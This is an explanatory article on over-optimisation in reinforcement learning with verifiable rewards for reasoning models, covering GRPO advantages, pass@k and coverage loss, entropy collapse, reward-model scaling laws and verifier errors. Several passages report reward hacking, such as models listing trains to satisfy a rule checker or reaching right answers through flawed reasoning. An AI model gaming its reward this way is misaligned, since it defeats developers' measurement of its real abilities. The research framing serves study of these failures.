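# Over-optimisation in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

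## How reasoning models are trained with rewards, and what over-optimisation means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Developers train such models by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program can check the answer, such as a number in mathematics or code that must pass tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name. Two months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that such rewards alone had raised the accuracy of its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition.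 The model had no worked solutions to imitate during this training.

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the rewarded score but performance on the intended goal stops improving or gets worse. A reasoning model may settle on one way of answering, lose the ability to solve problems it once could, adopt a method that breaks on slightly different tasks, or pick up a shortcut that earns the reward without the reasoning the task calls for. Most controlled experiments on these effects use open models of roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1, whose base model has 671 billion.

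### One training step

Suppose a language model is asked how many positive divisors 360 has. The answer is 24. The model picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. Eight attempts at the problem will therefore usually give eight different texts. One complete attempt, including the working and the answer, is called a rollout. The policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over all the responses it may give. The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning under discussion, and it may already have been fine-tuned. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a model that had only been pretrained, whereas the Tülu 3 team applied RLVR to a model already fine-tuned on example answers and on preferences between answers.

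The verifier, a program or sometimes another model, then determines whether a rollout earns the reward. In this example, it checks the number in the prescribed place, usually a box at the end, and returns 1 if the number is 24 and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it would run the code against test cases. DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the working between the right tags. Neither check measures the quality of the working.

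Suppose four of the eight rollouts end in 24. The training algorithm now has to turn eight ones and zeros into changes to the model. A common choice is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each rollout against the others on the same problem. The result is the rollout's advantage:

A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

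If four of eight rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one of the eight succeeds, it gets about +2.65 and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) start from this last property in their work on hard problems. They also use a simpler advantage, the reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

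The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the others. When the reward depends only on the final answer, all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage. If the problem is to count the divisors of 360, a rollout that makes a mistake midway and reaches 24 by luck gets the same advantage as one that factorises 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5 and multiplies 4 × 3 × 2.

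GRPO limits how far an update moves the policy in two ways. First, it takes the ratio of the sampled text's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that produced it, and clips this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, text with a positive advantage gets no further reinforcement once its probability has risen by a fifth. Second, the objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which the next part explains. The use of this penalty varies widely. DeepSeek set β to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, then cut it to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Qu and colleagues leave the penalty out by default.

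DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training repeated this process for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts. After the first step, every rollout comes from a policy that earlier rewards have changed, so a slight bias towards one kind of answer can reinforce itself.

### Pass@k, entropy, KL divergence and local optima

Developers usually quote accuracy on a single attempt, which hides a good deal. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

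pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.1 of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is 10%, its pass@8 is 57% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. Researchers use pass@k at large k to measure coverage, the share of problems that a model can solve at least once in many attempts.

Pass@1 and coverage can move in opposite directions. A model that solves each of two test problems 40% of the time has an average pass@1 of 40% and a pass@8 of 98%. If training leaves it always solving one problem and never the other, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@8 falls to 50%. An evaluation that measured only pass@1 would count this as progress. Sharpening is a milder change, in which training moves probability onto answers the model could already produce and adds no new ones.

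A hard problem is one that the current model rarely or never solves in the attempts allowed, though the exact threshold differs between studies. Qu and colleagues call a problem hard if pass@k stays near zero at a sufficiently large k. They tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct with values of k up to 128 and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per rollout, because a tighter token limit cuts off long solutions and makes easy problems look hard.

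Policy entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token choices are. For one token, it equals −Σ p log p, summed over the candidates' probabilities p. Two equally likely candidates give 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. Researchers average this over the positions in many rollouts. When entropy gets very low, the eight rollouts in a group are nearly alike, so the verifier usually gives them similar scores.

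KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from a reference model's. It equals Σ π log(π / π_ref), where π is the trained model's probability for a response and π_ref is the reference model's. Two identical models have a KL divergence of zero. If the reference model gives two responses 50% each and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.37.

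A local optimum is a behaviour that small changes cannot improve, although a larger change could. Suppose a model counts divisors by listing them and gets the right number seven times in ten. Factorising would do better once the model had mastered it, but the first attempts succeed only three times in ten. Those attempts mostly get negative advantages, so factorising can disappear from the rollouts before the model becomes good at it, and training cannot reinforce a method that no rollout uses.

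### Four failures that people confuse

Overfitting means doing well on the training problems and poorly on held-out ones. For example, a model has overfitted if it has memorised that 360 has 24 divisors but gets the number of divisors of 840 wrong. Both answers are graded the same way, as right or wrong, and testing the model on new problems reveals the failure.

In over-optimisation, the measure used to train a model diverges from the goal. Nathan Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online textbook, distinguishes this from overfitting by saying that an over-optimised model does get better at the measure, but the measure was never quite right. Testing on new problems with the same scoring will not reveal this, so a second measure, closer to what people wanted, is needed. The distinction is not entirely clear, since one can also describe overfitting as a case where the measure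 is the score on a finite set of examples and the goal is performance everywhere.

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the reward by exploiting a flaw in the check. Over-optimisation is a trend in two measurements during training. Many papers use the terms as synonyms, but over-optimisation can occur without an exploit. For example, a model can answer every mathematics problem honestly and correctly while its prose gets worse, because no reward depended on the prose.

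Loss of diversity means that the model's responses become more and more alike. It can happen even when the verifier is perfect and every rewarded answer is correct.

Reward hacking, over-optimisation and loss of diversity can all occur in a single run. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles that ask for the rule separating eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "it carries a red car". Some models engaged in reward hacking by listing the eastbound trains instead, and the checker accepted the list. Listing works just as well on new puzzles, so held-out problems under the same checker would show no overfitting. If training makes listing more common, the score rises while rule-finding declines, which is over-optimisation. If listing then replaces every other approach, diversity is lost as well.

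### From Goodhart's law to reasoning models

The general idea is older than language models. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when policymakers start to use it for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Keith Hoskin in 1996.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured and plotted the effect the adage describes. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Paying people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model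 labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy alone, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, flattened and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R follows

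R(d) = d (α − β log d)

under reinforcement learning, and R(d) = d (α − βd) under best-of-n sampling, where one draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constant α reflects how fast true reward grows with distance, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. A little calculus locates the turning point. Under reinforcement learning the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

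The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions then held up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves turned down later and more gently. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to the proxy scoring answers inaccurately when they are unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy would not explain the fall, because although some of the optimisation would go into selecting answers that the noise happened to favour, true reward would still rise slowly.

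The gold model is itself a stand-in for human judgement, so the curves don't show any gap between the labels and what people want. KL divergence is also of little use for comparing methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n does for a similar gain, and changes in behaviour unrelated to the reward increase KL without raising the reward.

Later work has mostly extended the curves rather than corrected them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much preference data a given amount of optimisation requires. Using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, they found that the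 attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. The gain therefore grows very slowly with data, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. Their experiments selected or reweighted finished answers and did not train a policy, so the law remains untested for reinforcement learning itself.

The pattern also appears in GRPO. In the legal-reasoning run of *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward improved from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% (42 correct) to 33% (28 correct). The KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01 at that point, so a low KL divergence does not rule out over-optimisation.

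In April 2025 Lambert, who had worked on Tülu 3, compared three eras of over-optimisation in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*. He says over-optimisation happens when the optimiser is stronger than the environment or the reward function it learns from. In the era of control tasks, the environment was too weak. A simulated "half-cheetah" that was meant to run learned to cartwheel instead, because that maximised its forward speed. A boat in the game CoastRunners circled a lagoon to hit reappearing targets and never finished the race. The reward function was the weak part in the RLHF era, and models optimised too far against it produced gibberish. One slide from a later lecture by Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, shows the word "Javascript" over and over.

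In the RLVR era, he wrote, over-optimisation makes models "super effective and even weirder". His example was OpenAI's o3, which solved tasks well although its explanations were poor. His comparison is a useful overview, but his essay relies partly on guesses about how OpenAI trained o3. His claim that outcomes do not suffer is also too generous, as the Tülu 3 experiments had already suggested.

### Why an exact checker seemed to remove the problem

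Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward to a learned reward model failing on unfamiliar answers. A program that compares a number with 24 has no training data, so it can't fail in this way, and it applies the same test throughout training. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks partly because it had seen reward hacking with them in large-scale training. It used a learned reward model for general helpfulness in the full DeepSeek-R1, and the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The team used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

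*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compared two verifiers for best-of-n selection. With a verifier that relies on execution, the true reward kept rising as n grew, up to 0.83. With a learned verifier, it peaked near n = 512 and fell to 0.10 at n = 2,048.

The exact checker therefore removes one important cause of over-optimisation, but it is exact only about what it checks. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that RLVR "inherits whatever its verifier gets wrong". A model can reach the correct final number through a flawed argument, and code can pass every available test but fail on inputs that the tests omit.

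In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show how reward can rise while correctness falls. Let p be the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong. Training increases p, but the objective does not include the share of correct rollouts, p(1 − q). If p rises from 60% to 70% while q rises from 10% to 30%, reward increases but the share of correct rollouts falls from 54% to 49%. In their idealised model of training, where the verifier never rejects a correct answer, this happens once the losses from a growing q outweigh the gains from a growing p. They also prove that the training record (prompts, rollouts, verdicts) has the same distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so detecting the errors requires information from outside the run.

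Over-optimisation can also happen when the verifier's verdicts are correct, because people want more from a model than the skill the reward checks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its working and was hard to read. Under the heading "Overoptimization Happens", the Tülu 3 team reported that models which moved further from their starting point usually had lower average scores across the whole set of evaluations, though one set of runs broke the pattern. Some of their 8-billion-parameter runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but those models tended to do worse elsewhere. The team released a checkpoint that scored 87.6%. Nothing in this case suggests that the verifier marked a wrong answer right; the training raised a narrow score while weakening abilities that were not rewarded.

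A verifier also assigns the same reward to a correct answer however often the model has produced it before. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the reward is only 1 or 0, plain policy-gradient training has no mechanism for preferring one fully correct policy to another. A model that can reach 24 in five different ways therefore gets the same reward as a model that has kept only one.

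## How training concentrates on answers the model already finds

Training tends to push a model towards a single correct route, usually the one it already took most often, even though all correct routes earn the same reward.

### The loop on a single problem

Suppose a model has three ways of answering the question of how many divisors 360 has. With probability 0.3 it factorises the number and gets 24, with probability 0.1 it lists the divisors and gets 24, and with probability 0.6 it makes a mistake and answers 22. The verifier rewards factorising and listing equally. However, in a group of eight rollouts, the chance that none uses factorising is only 6% (0.7^8), while the chance that none uses listing is 43% (0.9^8). When no rollout uses listing, the update cannot reinforce it, and only rollouts that use factorising can receive positive advantages.

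The same bias appears in the average update. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each option, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show that if every option has its own independent logit, one step of plain policy-gradient training changes it by

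new logit − old logit = η π A

where η is the learning rate, π is the option's current probability and A is its advantage. The average reward in the example is 0.4, so a correct rollout has an advantage of 0.6 and a wrong one −0.4 (leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation). The logit for factorising rises by 0.18η and the logit for listing by 0.06η. Factorising gets three times the push because the model samples it three times as often.

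After the update, the model factorises more often, so the next update pushes it even more strongly towards factorising relative to listing. If the average update is repeated in small steps, listing first rises to about 12%, because both correct routes take probability from the wrong answer. By the time accuracy reaches 90%, factorising is at 80% and listing is back at 10%. At 99% accuracy, factorising is at 95% and listing at 4%, and listing is missing from 72% of groups. The ratio between the two routes has gone from 3:1 to 24:1 even though the verifier has made no mistakes.

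If the two routes had started equally likely, the average update would have kept them that way. But chance differences between groups would still have made one more likely than the other, and the loop would then have widened the gap.

The example shows only the direction of the drift, because the routes in a real model share parameters and strengthening one can help or harm another. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also keeps the loop going late in training. When seven of eight rollouts are correct, each correct rollout's reward is only 0.125 above the mean, but the division raises its advantage to 0.38.

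### Why entropy falls

The loop usually lowers policy entropy, the spread of the model's next-token choices. For the same simplified model, Cui and colleagues derive the change in entropy over one step:

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov(log π, π A)

The covariance is positive when the options the model already favours also have high advantages, and entropy then falls. Rewarding a rare option makes the covariance negative and raises entropy. At the start of the divisor example, the most likely option is wrong, so the covariance is −0.08 and entropy rises. Once factorising has reached 80%, the covariance is +0.04 and entropy falls. Entropy collapse therefore depends on the model usually being right when it is confident. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on problems the model solved more often.

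A fall in entropy is not harmful in itself. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) gives a similar first-order estimate for a single sampled token. Applied to the divisor example when factorising is at 80%, the estimate implies that about nine-tenths of the expected fall comes from rollouts with the wrong answer, as training makes that mistake less likely.

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. They used no KL penalty or other control on entropy. Over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, an average of 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. Validation performance R followed entropy H along the curve

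R = −a e^H + b

with a and b fitted for each model and dataset. When entropy reaches zero, the curve ends at b − a, which the team treats as a ceiling on performance. They fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and predicted the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Swapping GRPO for two other algorithms left the fitted curve unchanged for Qwen2.5-7B.

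Both curves would also flatten if the model had learned what its training problems could teach it, so the good fit does not prove that the loss of entropy stops progress. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether reduced entropy causes the loss of coverage. They raised a trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens its token probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced entropy explains only part of the lost coverage.

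Token entropy alone is an unreliable warning sign that a model's answers are becoming less varied, because it can rise while their variety falls. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured both for ProRL-1.5B, which NVIDIA researchers trained for unusually long with several safeguards against entropy collapse. Its average token entropy was higher than its base model's (0.52 against 0.44), but the entropy of its final answers over 32 attempts was lower (0.66 against 1.30). Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, so some of that concentration was on correct answers.

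*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with more severe entropy collapse were also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy. Cui and colleagues note that experiments with other starting models, or with training data from outside the current policy, have produced different entropy patterns, so their curve is not a general law.

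### A reward with infinitely many best policies

The reward does not counter the drift, because all policies that are always correct earn the same reward. Marc Dymetman points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a problem with at least two correct responses has infinitely many such policies. In the divisor example, a policy could always use factorising, always use listing, or mix the two in any proportion. Which policy training reaches depends on the path it takes, and the loop pushes it towards the method that started ahead.

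All fully correct policies earn the same reward, but a KL penalty favours the one closest to the base model. Dymetman calls this policy the filtered model. It is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up, so in the example 30% and 10% become 75% and 25%. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.92, against 1.20 for a policy that always factorises. With a very small KL penalty, a policy free to take any form would therefore end near the 75–25 split.

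Dymetman argues that real models will often miss this target. A language model can easily put nearly all its probability on one correct text, because it only has to learn one next token at each position. Preserving the base model's proportions across all correct texts is much harder, and some models cannot represent that distribution. When the penalty is small, a slight gain in correctness outweighs a large loss of variety.

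He illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, which count as correct if the first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot match the last symbol to the first while varying the middle one. With a penalty coefficient of 0.2, the trained policy put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the filtered model would have given about 49% to the other six correct sequences. With a coefficient of 0.1, the policy put 97% on 000 alone. Under weak penalties, collapse occurred even when the policy could represent the filtered model, because the pull towards correctness was so strong early in training.

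An example with 27 sequences cannot show how strong the effect is in a language model, and Dymetman presents collapse as a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee. One result from Yue and colleagues fits this prediction. When they added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to GRPO training, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 ended up much lower than without the penalty.

### Training after the gains have stopped

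Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured what happens when training continues on problems the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on the MATH training set of about 7,500 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Over the run, the share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

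For the first five epochs, success on the training problems and accuracy on 500 held-out MATH problems improved together. After that, training success climbed from 68.69% to 77.06% while held-out accuracy stayed at around 72%, a pattern of ordinary overfitting.

The drawback appeared when Chen and colleagues allowed more attempts on two harder benchmarks: OlympiadBench, which has olympiad problems, and MinervaMath, which has undergraduate mathematics and science problems. Between epochs 5 and 20, three-quarters of the training schedule, average single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on the two rose 0.4 points, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 attempts (pass@256) fell 4.6 points, from 75.2% to 70.6%.

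Chen and colleagues call this overtraining, by which they mean further updates on a problem whose contribution to a chosen metric has already reached its maximum. If the metric is pass@256, that happens very early. Suppose one of eight rollouts is correct, and take 1/8 as the model's success probability. Then

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

so there is nothing left to gain. More generally, raising the success probability p by a small amount raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. With k = 256, this factor is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. By this measure, an update on any problem with at least one success in its group has almost no room to improve coverage, though it can still sharpen the policy.

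Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of p, which weakens the argument a little. A problem with p = 0.01 produces at least one success in about 8% of groups, and its pass@256 is 92%, which leaves some room for improvement. It is also common for a problem the model can solve to look unsolved. With p = 0.05, pass@256 is above 99.999%, but two-thirds of groups contain no success.

More seriously, the calculation treats each problem separately, although training on one problem can teach a model something it uses on another. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this happens, since after training their model solved some benchmark problems that it had failed before and that were not in its training set. An update on a solved problem may therefore widen coverage elsewhere, especially early in a run. Pass@256 fell after epoch 5, so by then the model was losing more coverage than it gained.

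### Whether RLVR adds abilities

RLVR may make a model more reliable without adding abilities, by raising the probability of correct answers the base model can already find. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this view. They compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. They used Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B for mathematics, and other models for code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined.

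Lucky guesses could explain the base models' success at large k. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the models' reasoning on the hardest GSM8K problems they had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The trained model had also solved 25, with correct reasoning for 23. Guessing is therefore an unlikely explanation on that benchmark. The evidence from the 2024 AIME is weaker, as few problems qualified and the base model had valid reasoning for five of six.

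The trained model's solutions were also among the texts that the base model was most likely to write, as one would expect if training had only sharpened its existing behaviour. This test covered only two AIME problems. A comparison with distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, was more informative. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k tested. A model of that size can therefore gain coverage, so size alone does not explain the narrowing in the RLVR runs.

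By contrast, the ProRL paper (2025) argued that prolonged RLVR expands what a model can solve, and that the narrowing appears mainly in domains where the base model was already well trained. Four of the paper's eight authors later co-wrote *The Invisible Leash* with Wu, which tests ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem.

Wu and colleagues checked each problem separately, counting a problem as gained if only the trained model solved it within the allowed attempts and as lost if only the base model did. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both models solved everything. On a puzzle that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% on one attempt and trailed by 30% to 40% after 1,024. On three other kinds of puzzle, including a different graph-colouring task, ProRL kept its lead at the largest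 number of attempts shown, so the claim that it expands coverage does hold in places. Over all the tasks, losses were larger for every trained model:

| Trained model | Source | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | Wu and colleagues | 48 | 175 |
| OLMo-2-1B | Wu and colleagues | 83 | 104 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | Wu and colleagues | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | Wu and colleagues | 16 | 23 |
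| Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 20 epochs | Chen and colleagues | 38 | 152 |

The problems and the number of attempts differ between rows, so only figures in the same row can be compared. With thousands of attempts per problem, even an occasional verifier error can cause an unsolved problem to be counted as solved, so the small differences for the 14-billion-parameter models are uncertain.

ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained 48 problems, 39 of them outside mathematics. This fits the ProRL paper's point about domains the base model knew less well, but the model also lost 113 problems outside mathematics.

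Chen and colleagues accept that total coverage falls, but they argue that a net decline in pass@256 can hide new abilities behind larger losses. They followed 265 benchmark problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts before training. At epoch 2, the model solved 70 of them at least once. At epoch 20, it solved only 38, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

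Many of these gains may be due to chance. A problem can go from no successes to one in 256 attempts without any change in the model, because a single success is equally likely to fall in either set of attempts. Five successes would all fall in the later set by chance only about 3% of the time. At epoch 20, 3 of the 38 gains involved five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. At least in this run, the evidence for lost abilities is much stronger than the evidence for new ones.

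The dispute is partly about what counts as new. A softmax gives every possible text some probability, so in a strict sense every solution is already in the base model. Suppose a base model finds a proof once in a billion attempts and a trained model finds it once in ten. Mathematically this is sharpening, but in any practical test the base model would fail and the proof would count as a new ability. Wu and colleagues define access relative to a fixed number of attempts, which makes the question measurable but makes the answer depend on that number. RLVR could not produce such an improvement by rewarding that proof alone, because training would almost never sample it, so the model would have to learn the skills from easier problems.

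*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of test, counting coverage as having grown if a trained model solves problems that its base model failed with an equally large number of attempts. It attributes the limit to standard RLVR, which has no successful rollouts to learn from on those problems, and argues that a better order of training problems can overcome it. Yue and colleagues also left open whether much larger training runs would let the trained model overtake the base model, after finding that raising the number of rollouts from 8 to 32 improved pass@k only slightly and did not do so.

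In the models tested, RLVR produces a few gains that remain after careful counting, but there is good evidence that standard RLVR loses more problems than it gains when many attempts are allowed. Wu and colleagues also found that further training does not inevitably cause this loss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset in two ways, by imitating worked solutions and by DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts, imitation maintained or raised coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% against imitation's 36.0% with a single attempt, but 55.2% against 66.9% with 256.

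### What the mathematics of autumn 2026 says about the ceiling

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved open problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The systems could not have memorised proofs that nobody had written, so the small-model experiments do not establish a general limit on what trained AI systems can discover. A ceiling measured on a model with 7 billion parameters applies to that model, its training and the number of attempts allowed.

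The proofs do not show that reinforcement learning made a system more capable than its base model. Pretraining on more data, a larger network, tools and many attempts could all have contributed, and a successful proof does not show how often the base model would have found it. The system may also have lost coverage on other problems during training. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to run both models on the same problems, with the same tools and number of attempts, and count the problems gained and lost.

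## Why unsolved problems stall training, and why drilling on them causes forgetting

A model learns almost nothing from RLVR on problems it never solves. When a training set mixes hard and easy problems, the easy ones can dominate the updates. Training only on hard problems preserves more coverage, but if it goes on too long, the model starts to forget how to solve easier ones.

### Groups with no success

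When all eight rollouts on a problem fail, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of zero, so the rewards don't change the model. (The group's standard deviation is also zero, so training code normally adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A rollout with one slip in the last line is treated the same as one that is nonsense throughout. If the run has a KL penalty, it still acts on these rollouts, but it can only pull the model back towards the reference model.

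The chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a success is the problem's pass@8, which is 7.7% at a 1% success rate. At a 0.1% success rate it is 0.8%, and 20 passes through the training set give a 15% chance of ever seeing a success if the rate stays the same. Groups of 64 would raise the chance for the 1% problem to 47%, but would require eight times as many rollouts. Adding problems to each batch does not help, because GRPO compares a rollout only with others on the same problem.

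Unsolved problems are common. When Qu and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, the model solved fewer than half of them at least once in 32 attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. Many training systems also drop groups with identical rewards to save computation, so they skip these problems.

The philosopher Toby Ord describes the same difficulty in terms of information in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only when the model succeeds half the time. In general the average is

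H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At a success rate of one in a thousand, learning whether a rollout succeeded gives about 0.011 bits of information on average. A success gives about 10 bits, but a failure gives only 0.0014. If a rollout takes 10,000 tokens, the model gets roughly a millionth of a bit per token, whereas Ord estimates that late pretraining offers about 3 bits per token.

Ord warns that these figures are upper limits and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. The argument explains why learning from hard problems takes so many attempts. It does not show that a model gets stuck in a local optimum, since enough attempts would produce the missing successes.

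### How solvable problems crowd out hard ones

A model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on one can help or harm another. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed how this can stall reinforcement learning on tasks an agent does badly. The stall occurs only when progress on one task harms another and the agent learns from its own attempts, which give it little useful data on tasks it rarely gets right.

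The cost of learning from one's own attempts is visible in the gradient. Suppose a single adjustable number θ controls the chance of success, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). A small increase in θ then raises p at the rate

dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

The factor 1 − p shrinks as the model has less left to gain. The factor p is there because the model must produce a success before training can reinforce it. Supervised training on a correct answer has only the factor 1 − p, because the data supply the answer even if the model would never have found it.

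At p = 0.3 the reinforcement learning factor is 0.21, and at p = 0.001 it is about 0.001, so the easier problem gets 210 times the push. The supervised factors are 0.7 and 0.999, so the harder problem gets a slightly larger push. GRPO gives rare successes extra weight by dividing by the standard deviation, but with groups of eight the easier problem still gets about 156 times the push on average, because nearly every group on the hard problem contains no success.

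Schaul and colleagues added a conflict between tasks in a toy problem small enough to solve exactly. An agent faces two situations, and action 1 is correct in situation 1 and action 2 in situation 2. Some of the agent's parameters affect only one situation, but one parameter makes action 1 more likely in both, so learning situation 1 makes situation 2 worse. Let a be the value of p(1 − p) in the situation the agent handles better, and b its value in the other. The success rate in the harder situation then changes at the rate

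2b² − ab

This is negative whenever b is less than half of a. If the agent succeeds 30% of the time in the easier situation, its success rate in the harder one will fall if it is below about 12%. That rate recovers once the agent has nearly mastered the easier situation, which shrinks a, but by then progress may be extremely slow. When the two success rates are 99.9% and 0.1%, total success grows about 8,000 times more slowly than when they are 90% and 10%. With eight conflicting tasks, the agent learned most of them one at a time, with a longer wait before each new one.

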